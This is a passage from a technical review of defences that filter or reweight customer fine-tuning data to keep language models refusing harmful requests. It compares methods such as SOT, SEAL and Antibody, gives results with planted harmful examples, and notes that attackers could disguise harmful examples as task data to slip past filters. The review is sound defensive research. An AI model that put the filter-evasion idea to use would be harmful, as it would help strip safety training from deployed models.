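| Changes in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.0% |

Filtering by influence scores removed more of the risky examples than comparing internal activity did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. The share of harmful examples removed is therefore not enough to judge a filter. Luo and colleagues used the same type of score, so poorly chosen examples may partly explain why reweighting had so little effect in their study. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the chosen examples as agreement did more damage on HarmBench than rewriting random ones.

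The judge's result is encouraging for a provider in case A, who wants to give harmful examples a weight of zero. Although the judge missed 163 of the 6,000 risky examples, the retrained model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers would be 0.4%, but they came from only eight questions.

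## Has matching data to a safe reference preserved safety in experiments?

Rosser and Lee's most successful filter was a language model that judged each example separately. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Haozhong Wang, Zhuo Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole dataset with a safe reference, which is much closer to what the theorems are about. Its method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), greatly reduced harmful answers from models fine-tuned on data with planted harmful examples, but nearly all of the reduction came from deleting examples rather than weighting the loss.

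### Optimal transport with two examples

The optimal transport distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability. Moving probability from one example to another costs the amount moved times the distance between them. Suppose a customer's file contains only a homework answer and a bomb recipe, and the safe reference contains two examples with probability 1/2 each. There is also a harmful reference with a single example. The distances are:

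| | Safe example 1 | Safe example 2 | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bomb recipe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the customer's two examples have weight 1/2 each, the transport plan with the smallest average distance moves the homework answer to safe example 1 and the bomb recipe to safe example 2. That average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, compared with 0.55 for the opposite pairing. If the homework answer has all the weight, half of it goes to each safe example, and the distance to the safe reference falls to 0.20. The distance to the harmful reference rises from 0.55 to 0.90.

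SOT looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

(1 − λ) · OT(weighted data, safe reference) − λ · OT(weighted data, harmful reference),

where OT is the optimal transport distance. The first term pulls the weighted data towards the safe reference and the second pushes them away from the harmful one. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, moving all the weight to the homework answer lowers the objective from −0.10 to −0.35.

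In practice, Wang, Li and colleagues use a faster approximation that favours spreading probability over many routes. At their setting, 88% of the probability in the equal-weights example would still take the two lowest-cost routes to the safe reference, and the cost would rise from 0.35 to 0.374. They compute distances from the aligned model's last-layer vectors at the last token of each request and answer. Learning the weights takes 250 steps with 200 of the customer's examples in each, so an example in a file of 5,000 is used in about ten steps.

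The resulting weights differ from density ratios, which in case A would be 0 for harmful examples and 1.11 for harmless ones. In the researchers' plot, the learned weights are scaled to average about 1, and they average 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for harmless ones. Such weights reduce the harmful share of the data only from 10% to about 7.8%.

Optimal transport also doesn't need overlap, because it can always move probability to distant examples, although longer moves add more to the total distance. This is convenient, but it means there is no infinite value to warn that overlap is missing. In case C, the data contain no refusals and the KL divergence is infinite, but SOT would still return a full set of weights and a finite distance.

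The paper proves no bound on safety. A simple bound is possible if a model's losses on any two examples differ by at most L nats per unit of distance between their vectors. The average losses on two distributions then differ by at most L times the optimal transport distance between them, because the transport plan pairs all the probability in one with probability in the other. But L could be very large, because a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request may have similar vectors and very different losses. The limit would also have to hold for the fine-tuned model's losses, while the vectors come from the model before fine-tuning.

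### Nearly equal weights

Once it has learned the weights, SOT keeps the 4,000 examples with the highest weights and drops the other 1,000. It then trains on a weighted loss in which example i has the weight

exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ),

where the sum runs over the 4,000 selected examples.

As printed, this formula makes the weights almost identical. The original weights add up to 1 over 5,000 examples, so they average 0.0002. In the plot they range from about 0.7 to 1.2 times that average, or 0.00014 to 0.00024, so their exponentials range from 1.00014 to 1.00024. The effective sample size is then 4,000 to within a ten-thousandth of an example.

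The researchers may have rescaled the weights before taking exponentials, but the appendix doesn't mention this and the paper doesn't link to any code. If they first scaled the weights to average 1, the largest final weight would be at most about 1.65 times the smallest, and the effective sample size would be at least 3,760. In case B, by comparison, a refusal has 99 times the weight of any other example and the effective sample size is 198. With or without the rescaling, SOT is close to ordinary fine-tuning on a selected subset.

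### Results with planted harmful examples

The main experiments closely resemble case A. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 10% came from dialogues in which people tried to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. The rest came from one of four tasks: general instructions (SlimOrca), sorting news articles by topic (AGNews) and two sets of mathematics problems (MetaMathQA and GSM8K). The safe reference was 50 harmless examples from the same task, and the harmful reference was 5,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two epochs.

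To measure harmfulness, they gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 unseen prompts from the same red-teaming dataset as the planted examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, classified each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first and Qwen3-8B second in each cell.

| Method | SlimOrca | AGNews | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
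| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6 / 64.9 | 29.1 / 62.6 | 37.1 / 67.0 | 40.3 / 66.5 |
| Random 80% of the data | 36.0 / 63.5 | 23.9 / 64.4 | 39.9 / 67.1 | 48.2 / 66.5 |
| 100 safety examples added | 41.6 / 61.2 | 25.6 / 63.7 | 32.0 / 67.0 | 36.8 / 68.4 |
| Quality filter using GPT-4 | 35.2 / 23.2 | 31.0 / 62.3 | 27.6 / 66.2 | 7.5 / 27.8 |
| SEAL | 36.1 / 65.1 | 28.8 / 65.9 | 29.5 / 29.9 | 39.2 / 65.4 |
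| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 64.8 / 39.1 | 25.1 / 37.0 | 24.9 / 63.0 | 13.2 / 56.2 |
| DSIR | 23.5 / 16.8 | 9.0 / 30.0 | 7.5 / 28.1 | 7.6 / 24.2 |
| SOT | 19.7 / 16.6 | 5.4 / 23.9 | 3.3 / 21.3 | 7.4 / 23.1 |

SOT has the lowest rate in every column. It also did best on a set of legal questions, where Llama gave harmful answers to 10.5% of prompts after SOT and 25.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. SOT usually did little harm to performance on the customer's task. On AGNews, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.9%, and on SlimOrca its average helpfulness, which a language model scored from 1 to 5, rose from 3.76 to 3.90.

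DSIR is the most relevant comparison because it selects examples using estimated density ratios. Although it estimates them from word counts alone, harmfulness with DSIR was within 7 percentage points of harmfulness with SOT in every case, and within 0.2 points in two cases. The larger difference was in usefulness. DSIR reduced Llama's accuracy on AGNews to 75.7%, and Qwen's helpfulness score on GSM8K was 3.12 with DSIR and 4.12 with SOT. However, DSIR did better than SOT on GSM8K with a third model, Gemma-3-4b-it, whose helpfulness score was 4.64 with DSIR and 4.24 with SOT.

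Part of DSIR's weakness may come from selecting short texts. Fine-tuning on DSIR's selection from SlimOrca took 17.6 minutes, while fine-tuning on the same number of examples chosen by SOT, SEAL or at random took 33.9 minutes. This suggests DSIR chose much shorter examples, which would probably contain fewer worked answers.

SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which learn weights from a safety loss, were tested here in the researchers' own set-up, and other settings might suit them better. According to *Antibody* (2026), SEAL learns its weights with the help of an alignment dataset and uses them only to rank examples for selection. In this comparison it had 50 safe examples as guidance. On SlimOrca it found hardly any of the planted examples, which would explain why Llama gave harmful answers at almost the same rate as after random selection.

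The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the defences. Random selection leaves the harmful share at about 10%, but it changed Llama's rate by −6.6 to +7.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling error in a test of 1,000 prompts would typically account for only about 2 points. The rest may come from shorter training or chance differences between runs. The paper gives no error bars, so a gap of a few points between two methods in the table means little. The reductions from ordinary fine-tuning to SOT, which range from 23 to 48 points, are far too large for this variation to explain.

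The paper also doesn't report how often the models gave harmful answers before fine-tuning, in the main text or the appendix, so we can't tell how much of the original safety SOT preserved. Llama's 19.7% on SlimOrca would be close to full preservation if it had started at 15%, but most of that harm would be new if it had started at 2%. The same model ended at 3.3% after training on MetaMathQA, which is weak evidence that training on SlimOrca made it less safe, even after selection, though training on mathematics might also have made the model worse at giving harmful advice.

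### Which part of the method does the work?

The researchers removed or replaced parts of SOT in further runs with Llama on SlimOrca.

| Version | Harmful answers | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6% | 3.76 |
| Weighted loss on all 5,000 examples | 37.7% | 3.75 |
| Selection without a weighted loss | 20.5% | 3.83 |
| Pull towards the safe reference only | 22.4% | 3.78 |
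| Push from the harmful reference only | 44.1% | 3.78 |
| A different harmful reference | 19.4% | 3.84 |
| A general safe reference | 54.3% | 3.82 |
| Full method | 19.7% | 3.90 |

Selection alone accounts for 22.1 of the 22.9 points by which the full method reduced harmful answers. Wang, Li and colleagues describe selection and weighting as complementary, but the evidence that weighting helps is weak. Adding the weighted loss to selection changed 8 answers in 1,000. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the versions with and without weighting trained on an almost identical loss, and even the rise in helpfulness from 3.83 to 3.90 would be noise.

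Weighting without selection lowered the rate by 4.9 points, less than the 6.6 points from dropping a random fifth of the data. Weights of 0.77 and 1.01 leave most of the harmful signal in place, so a small effect is expected. This experiment therefore doesn't show that weighting fails when the weights are accurate.

SOT separates harmful examples from the rest much better by rank than by the size of their weights. On SlimOrca, it removed nearly all the harmful examples after dropping only a small part of the data. The pull alone removed most of them by the time it had dropped about 20% of the data, the share that SOT drops, which explains why it did almost as well as the full method. The push alone ranked the examples poorly and gave no protection.

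The ranking also removes examples that are odd but not dangerous. In one case from the appendix, SOT gave a low weight to a request to correct the capitalization in a sentence about noise in a yard. Dropping such examples may have made the model more useful. SOT is therefore partly a quality filter, and the GPT-4 filter, which also screens for low-quality examples, did nearly as well as SOT on GSM8K with Llama.

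### Why a general safe reference made things worse

The most important result for the theory is the 54.3% in the table. The researchers replaced the 50 SlimOrca examples with safe answers from BeaverTails and changed nothing else, and the model gave more harmful answers than it did with no defence.

A likely reason is that the distances reflected topic more than safety. BeaverTails contains many questions about crime, drugs and violence, and its safe answers cover the same subjects as its harmful ones. A planted example about making drugs may therefore be closer to this reference than a harmless request to summarise a film. If SOT ranked the planted examples highly, it could have kept all 500 while dropping 1,000 harmless ones, raising the harmful share from 10% to 12.5%. That increase alone seems too small to explain the 11.7-point rise in the harmfulness rate, so chance or the loss of useful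 harmless examples may also have contributed. The paper doesn't report how many planted examples remained.

In these experiments, the reference that worked contained only ordinary tasks, while the general safety reference failed. The successful reference showed what the customer's normal data looked like, and anything unlike it was likely to be one of the planted examples. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about refusals, because that requires harmful requests in the reference.

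Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, report a more encouraging use of general safety data. They also fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary instructions and red-teaming dialogues, but from a large pool of safe answers they chose as references those that conflicted most with the current training updates, and added the gradient of those references to each update. On the mixture, their safety score was at least 5.1 points higher than that of the best competing method, and the study's baselines included SOT. The score is a win rate against ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. Because the model learns directly from the safe answers, this is evidence for adding safety data, not for reweighting the customer's data towards those answers.

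### How much of the theory applies to this test?

Several conditions for importance weighting held in the SOT experiments. The safe reference came from the same task as 90% of the customer's examples, so the data covered the reference and the ideal weights were no larger than 1.11. Requests in the reference also had the same kind of answers in the customer's data, because the planted requests came from elsewhere.

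But the reference contained no red-teaming prompts, so even perfect weights would not have guaranteed anything about the harmful answers the researchers measured. Those answers depended on how much earlier safety training the model retained once the harmful examples were removed.

The total variation bound from domain adaptation would even have ranked the datasets wrongly. Treat the 5,000 examples as the whole distribution, as before, and let Q be the 4,500 harmless ones. Suppose selection removes all 500 harmful examples and 500 harmless ones to meet its quota of 1,000 removals. The remaining data lack a ninth of Q, so their total variation from Q is 0.111, compared with 0.10 for the original data. With losses of up to 500 nats, the bound rises from 100 to 111 nats, although selection has removed everything harmful. Total variation gives equal weight to a missing homework answer and an added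 bomb recipe, but they can have very different effects on refusals.

The experiments also favoured any method that detects unusual examples, because the planted dialogues came from a different dataset and differed from the task data in subject, style and probably length. A customer trying to get harmful examples past the filter could write them as mathematics problems or in the format of the legal task. The paper acknowledges that SOT may miss kinds of harm absent from its harmful reference, but it doesn't test harmful examples disguised to match its safe reference.

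Testing on prompts from the same source as the planted examples makes the damage from ordinary fine-tuning easy to see but reveals less about other prompts. *DataShield* tests SOT independently with different prompts, measuring how often attacks succeed after fine-tuning four other models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On HEx-PHI, SOT lowered the success rate for Phi-3-medium from 62.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 25.1%, compared with 59.1% for random removal. Across the four models, SOT lowered the rate by 45% to 60% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. On HarmBench, the rate for Phi-3-medium fell from 76.0% to 32.8%. SOT's benefit is therefore not limited to the prompts in the original paper, although this is again evidence about selecting data, and there were no planted examples to find.

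### What a test of case B would need

None of these experiments tests whether a provider can use reweighting to strengthen a few good examples already in the customer's data, which is the method's most distinctive promise. In case B, those examples are 50 refusals, and SOT as described could easily fail to give them more weight. If the safe reference were a random sample of 50 examples from the customer's data, it would have a 61% chance of containing no refusals. The harmful reference could also lower the refusals' weights because they contain the same requests as harmful examples. In one appendix case, weighting by the harmful reference alone gave a low weight to a refusal to provide Taylor Swift's home address. The full method gave it a high weight, but one example doesn't show that this happens reliably.

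The comparison in which the researchers added 100 safety examples comes closest to testing density-ratio weights. Those examples made up 2% of the data, alongside 500 harmful ones, and lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 1 point for Llama on SlimOrca. The researchers could have used the same file for a real test by matching it to a reference with half safety examples and no harmful ones. Each safety example would then need a weight of 25.5, each harmless task example 0.57 and each harmful example 0. The effective sample size would be about 391, so the experiment would also show whether a model can learn well from such uneven weights.

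The test should compare this weighted run with one that deletes the harmful examples but leaves the other weights equal. Otherwise, any improvement could come from deletion, as it did with SOT. A third run should add new refusals until they have the same total weight, to test whether repeating 100 examples is worse than training on more varied ones. All the runs need the same number of training steps.

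*SPARD* (2026) tests a defence that adds safe examples and also modifies the training updates. Its results suggest that both the number and the variety of refusals matter. *SPARD* fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with harmful data from BeaverTails. Without safe examples, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, while adding 3% to 10% gave strong protection. In a separate comparison, choosing safe examples for relevance and diversity instead of at random lowered the average attack success rate by 6.4 points, to 9.45%. A provider who only reweights can't choose which refusals the customer has supplied, so a test of case B should include files whose refusals all concern one topic.

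The researchers would also have to measure refusals before fine-tuning, use harmful prompts from sources other than the training data, and check that the model still answers harmless requests that look dangerous. They would need more than one run per method. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, as the random-selection results for Llama roughly suggest, five runs of each version would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between two versions. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as SOT's, but not one as small as the 0.8 points that its weighted loss added to selection.

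## Do weights learned from a safety loss preserve more?

SOT gives a customer's example a low weight if it looks unlike the safe reference. Other methods base the weight on how the example affects the model. The provider keeps a safe set, trains on the weighted customer data, and measures the resulting model's log-loss on the safe set. An example loses weight if learning from it raises that loss. The provider doesn't have to estimate densities or choose a distance between texts.

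In the version of case A where 450 of the 500 harmful requests have compliant answers and 50 have refusals, assume the safe set consists of refusals of such requests. A model flexible enough to reproduce the weighted data refuses these requests at the rate that refusals occur in that data. With equal weights, it refuses 10% of the time and its loss on the safe set is 2.3 nats, ignoring differences in wording. If the compliant answers keep a tenth of their weight, it refuses 53% of the time and the loss is 0.64 nats. If their weight is zero, the loss is zero. Density ratios also give these answers zero weight, so the two approaches agree here.

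However, the weights of the 4,500 harmless examples have no effect on the loss in this model. A provider that uses only a safety loss has no reason to keep the data the customer is paying to train on.

### How SEAL ranks examples

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets this up as a two-level problem. The lower level finds the model that minimises the weighted loss on the customer's data. The upper level chooses the weights so that this model has the lowest possible loss on the safe set. The weights are positive and add up to 1 because SEAL computes them from adjustable scores with a softmax (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials).

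Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the weights. SEAL instead adjusts the model and the weights together to minimise

(1 − γ) · (safe loss) + γ · (weighted customer loss − lowest possible weighted customer loss),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The second bracket is a penalty for fitting the customer's data less well than the lower level requires.

The full algorithm estimates that penalty by training two copies of the model, the first on the safe set and the weighted customer data, and the second on the weighted customer data alone. If the first copy has the higher loss on an example, fitting the safe set has made that example harder to fit, so its score falls. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 1.5 nats per token under the first copy and 0.5 under the second, while a homework answer has losses of 2.0 and 1.9. The gaps are 1.0 and 0.1, so the harmful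 answer's score falls much faster. Each gap is the log of the ratio between the two copies' probabilities for the answer, averaged over its tokens, so SEAL is closer to density-ratio weighting than it looks.

The main experiments leave out the second copy to save memory. Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large model could fit every example with a loss near zero, but positive weights can't influence what such a model learns. SEAL avoids this problem because its last step uses the weights only to rank the examples, then fine-tunes normally on the top 80%.

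The shortcut also changes the ranking. Using only the first copy's losses of 1.5 and 2.0, the homework answer's weight now falls faster than the harmful answer's. In the run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, γ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the safe set dominated the objective throughout. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well a model trained on the safe set fits each example, which is close to how much the example resembles the safe set.

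The safe set suited the test unusually well. The fine-tuning data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from red-teaming dialogues. The safe set was another 112,000 SlimOrca instructions, so it resembled the harmless part of the data rather than a collection of refusals. (In the SOT experiments, where SEAL had only 50 safe examples, it often did little better than ordinary fine-tuning.) The lowest-ranked examples included a request for help training a dog to attack people, but also a harmless request for a sentence about the headquarters of the European University Association. Keeping 80% of the data removes about 22,400 examples, which is almost exactly the number of potentially unsafe ones, but a provider who doesn't know the harmful share can't choose the cut-off so well.

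### What SEAL's win rates show

Shen and colleagues report each model's win rate against an ordinarily fine-tuned model. GPT-4 picks the better of the two answers, so 50% means no difference. The table gives these rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Merlinite-7B on two sets of prompts, Anthropic's HH test set and HEx-PHI.

| Method | Llama, HH | Llama, HEx-PHI | Merlinite, HH | Merlinite, HEx-PHI |
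|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the data | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Safety examples added | 58.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 61.5 |
| SEAL and safety examples | 67.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 64.9 |

A win rate of 69.3% means that GPT-4 preferred the model's response in 69.3% of comparisons, not that the model refused 69.3% of the requests. Suppose that GPT-4 always prefers a refusal to a harmful answer and otherwise chooses at random. The win rate is then 50% plus half the fall in harmful compliance, so 69.3% implies a fall of 38.6 percentage points. That could be a fall from 40% to 1.4%, or from 95% to 56.4%.

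Even this conversion fails if GPT-4 rates some refusals above others. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks for help stealing a company's data. The reference model declines but mentions that online tutorials teach hacking. The other model only declines, and GPT-4 rates its response higher. One model's win rate against another could therefore be far from 50% even if both refuse every request.

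If the test used all 330 HEx-PHI instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 2.8 points. SEAL's 13-point lead over random selection on Llama is then unlikely to be due to chance, but its 4.8-point lead over adding safety examples could be.

A further comparison on Merlinite suggests that much of the benefit came from training on less data. Averaged over the two sets of safety prompts, the win rate was 19.1 points above 50% after training on the 80% of the data that SEAL selected, compared with 5.0 points for a random 80%. With 20% of the data, the gains were 14.2 points for SEAL and 15.2 for random selection. A random fifth has the same share of unsafe examples as the full data, but only about 4,400 of them, and training on it takes a fifth as many steps. Random selection also avoids learning a ranking, which took SEAL 20 hours with a smaller model, compared with 16 hours for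 ordinary fine-tuning in the same study.

The benign fine-tuning data contained few harmful examples for SEAL to filter out. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a win rate of 52.6% after SEAL dropped a tenth of the data and 53.5% after random selection, a difference well within sampling error.

### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, treat both the weights and the model's parameters as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler looks for likely values given the customer's data and a safe set. A low loss counts as high probability, so the posterior, meaning the distribution after seeing the data, is proportional to

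prior · exp( −safe loss − weighted customer loss + lowest possible weighted customer loss ),

where the losses are totals over the examples. Apart from the prior and the scaling, the exponent is SEAL's penalised objective with the sign reversed. The scheduler also drops the last term, on the assumption that it is near zero.

The method samples from the posterior by repeating two steps. It first changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the safe loss and the weighted customer loss, and adds a little random noise. It then updates the example weights in the same way. Because the weights come from a softmax, an example gains weight when its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight when its loss is above. When raw scores were used as weights instead, all the weights fell together and the model's accuracy on the customer's task was zero.

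The most important difference between the scheduler and SEAL is which model the customer receives. SEAL discards the model it used to learn the weights and fine-tunes the aligned model on the selected examples. The scheduler delivers the model from the joint training, which was trained throughout on the safe set of harmful requests with safe answers.

In the main tests, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, most of them film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. The safe set held another 1,000 examples. With 10% harmful data, a moderation model flagged 1.2% of answers to harmful prompts after training with the scheduler, compared with 33.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 8.3% with Booster, the best competing defence, which prepares a model in advance by simulating harmful fine-tuning. With 90% harmful data, the rates were 1.5% with the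 scheduler and 75.9% with Booster. The harmful examples came from the same collection as the safe set, but the scheduler's rate stayed below 2% when the researchers took them from two other sources.

### How much comes from the weights?

Hu and colleagues removed the safe set and the weights in separate runs with 30% harmful data.

| Training | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, no safe set | 78.1% | 93.8% |
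| Safe set, no learned weights | 11.2% | 93.7% |
| Safe set and learned weights | 1.2% | 93.3% |
| Booster | 40.6% | 92.1% |

Mixing in the safe set without weights did far better than Booster. Adding the weights lowered the rate by another 10 points, which is too much to be sampling error in a test of 1,000 prompts. This is better evidence for weighting than the 0.8-point difference in the SOT study. But the run without weights still trained on all 300 harmful examples at full strength, so deleting those examples might have worked as well as weighting did.

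The run in the first row had no safe set, so harmful answers no longer had a consistently higher loss than harmless ones, and the weights could not reliably distinguish them. Unlike the defences it was compared with, the scheduler has no separate alignment stage before fine-tuning, so nothing in this run taught the model to refuse. The low scores in the other runs therefore show that a model can learn refusals alongside the customer's task, which isn't the same as preserving refusals it had already learned.

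Chen and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Two to Tango*. With the customer's examples held fixed, SOT-style weights improved safety, but less than adding suitable safe examples to the training updates did.

Hu and colleagues also used DSIR to select examples that resembled the same safe set. When 10% of the data was harmful, 56.1% of the resulting model's answers were harmful, compared with 33.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The harmful examples share their subjects with the safe set, so DSIR, which compares word counts, probably scored them highly. The same seems to have happened with the general safe reference in the SOT study. By contrast, a model trained to refuse such requests assigns a high loss to a compliant answer even when the words are similar. Differences in how the models were aligned beforehand may also have contributed to DSIR's poor result.

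The harmful scores may also be too low because the scheduler may have been trained on refusals of some of the test prompts. *Antibody* reports that the BeaverTails splits used in earlier studies overlap between alignment, attack and evaluation, and Hu and colleagues largely follow the set-up of those studies. On XSTest, which has different prompts, the scheduler's model fully answered 11% of the unsafe requests and fully refused 21.2% of the safe ones. The 11% is probably too high, since one of the answers counted as compliance rejected the racist premise of the question.

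The safe set may also explain the scheduler's worst result in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, where Llama gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on SlimOrca with the scheduler than after ordinary fine-tuning. The safe set was 50 harmless examples from the customer's task. If the scheduler used this set, the joint training contained no examples of refusals, and harmful answers stood out only because they differed from the task. That difference is a weak signal in a dataset as varied as SlimOrca. But the scheduler reduced harmful answers from Qwen on the same dataset, so the safe set can't be the whole explanation, and chance may have played a part.

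### What convergence to a posterior guarantees

Hu and colleagues cite a theorem under which the sampler's distribution approaches the posterior in total variation. If the distance fell to 0.05, the chance of ending up with an unsafe model would be within 5 percentage points of the posterior probability of such models. Nobody has calculated that probability, and the theorem doesn't bound it. It only shows convergence to a distribution that the researchers defined through losses, so a claim about refusals would need a separate proof.

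The version that worked best also violates the theorem's assumptions. One of them requires a pull towards the centre that grows with distance, which keeps the sampler from drifting arbitrarily far. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, and the flat prior that gave the best results doesn't restrain the scores either. The scores can therefore drift without limit, and the formula doesn't define a proper probability distribution for the sampler to converge to. A Gaussian prior would supply the pull, but with the Gaussian priors that Hu and colleagues tried, between 20.1% and 21.8% of the answers were harmful.

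Even with such a prior, the theorem requires very small steps. The largest permitted step shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of unknowns. For ten million parameters, it is at most 10⁻¹⁴ times a constant that depends on the posterior. The experiments used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

### Antibody: would the model rather refuse?

*Antibody* uses the aligned model itself to judge the examples. For each request in a training batch, it compares the log-loss of a stock refusal with that of the customer's target answer:

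score = (loss of the refusal) − (loss of the target answer).

A softmax over the batch turns the scores into weights. Suppose an aligned model has a loss of 10 nats on refusing a harmful request and 60 on the compliant answer. The score is 10 − 60 = −50. For a harmless request with losses of 40 and 30, the score is +10. If both examples are in the same batch, the harmful one gets practically no weight. The weight is proportional to the ratio of two answers' probabilities under one model. This isn't a density ratio, so the change-of-measure identity doesn't apply.

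The method depends on the model still preferring refusals during fine-tuning, so *Antibody* also changes the earlier alignment stage. While the model learns to refuse, an extra loss term penalises it if a small step towards harmful answers would greatly lower the loss on those answers. This makes the gradients from harmful examples small when fine-tuning begins. A second term trains the model to keep refusing after such a step, so harmful examples should still get low weights after fine-tuning has done some damage.

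The researchers added these parts one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, 80% of them math problems from GSM8K and 20% harmful. The results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment and fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Smaller harmful gradients after alignment | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, with weights | 4.4% | 13.8% |
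| The same, with refusal training after a harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The weights lowered the rate by 8.6 points, this time without any safe examples in the fine-tuning stage. They also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, perhaps because the softmax is steep. Two harmless examples whose scores differ by 5 differ in weight by a factor of 148, so one example can dominate a batch. The experiment doesn't test the weights after ordinary alignment, and a provider that can't repeat the alignment stage would need that result.

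A combination that doesn't weight examples did nearly as well as *Antibody*. It aligns the model with Booster and then fine-tunes it with Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and refusals. Averaged over three tasks, Llama gave harmful answers to 1.8% of prompts with this combination and 1.3% with *Antibody*, which also had better task accuracy. With Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 2.7% with the combination and 4.7% with *Antibody*.

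*Antibody* did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. After 100 epochs, 24.2% of Llama's answers were harmful, compared with 11.4% for Lisa alone. That result comes from a single run. The defence also weakened at high learning rates.

The theory in *Antibody* describes how one small training step changes the loss on a test request. If the harmless examples dominate the step and their gradients have little in common with those of a harmful request, the loss on that request hardly changes. This explains how the weights can help, but it doesn't bound the refusal rate or the change in loss over a whole training run.

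The weights would also hurt a provider in case B. Suppose the customer's file contains a refusal in the customer's own words with a loss of 15 nats, while the stock refusal has a loss of 10. The score is 10 − 15 = −5, and next to a harmless example with a score of +10, the refusal gets about three ten-millionths of the weight. The density ratio would give the refusal 99 times the weight of the harmless example.

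The weights in each batch add up to 1, so a batch of only harmful examples still trains the model at full strength. Such batches are extremely rare when at most 25% of the data is harmful, as in the researchers' tests, but every batch would be like this if a customer uploaded only harmful examples.

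## What happens when the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful?

In case C, the customer's file contains only harmless requests with helpful answers, so overlap fails and reweighting amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. The provider needs to know how much damage fine-tuning on such a file does.

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs trained a LoRA adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. They used five ordinary datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (coding instructions), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, then counted how many of 288 harmful requests each model complied with. The table gives the percentage of requests complied with for five of the models, with the range over the three adapter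 runs.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16–24 | 11–19 | 10–36 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

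Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 adapter runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K and MedQA mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Training all the parameters did more damage than training an adapter. Cao and colleagues trained all the parameters of two models, which ended with harmful compliance between 41% and 84% after the three instruction datasets.

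The theory doesn't distinguish between these five datasets. When half of the reference is refusals, each dataset is another example of case C, with the same distances from its reference and the same bound of 500 nats. Yet Llama complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K and up to 59% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

The random seed also matters. Runs on the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B ended at 10%, 13% and 36% in its three runs on Code-Alpaca. Sampling error in a test of 288 requests is less than 3 points, too little to explain that spread. A provider who calculates a limit from the dataset and its weights gets the same number for all three runs. That number would have to be at least 36% to hold for each of them, which is far too high for the run that ended at 10%.

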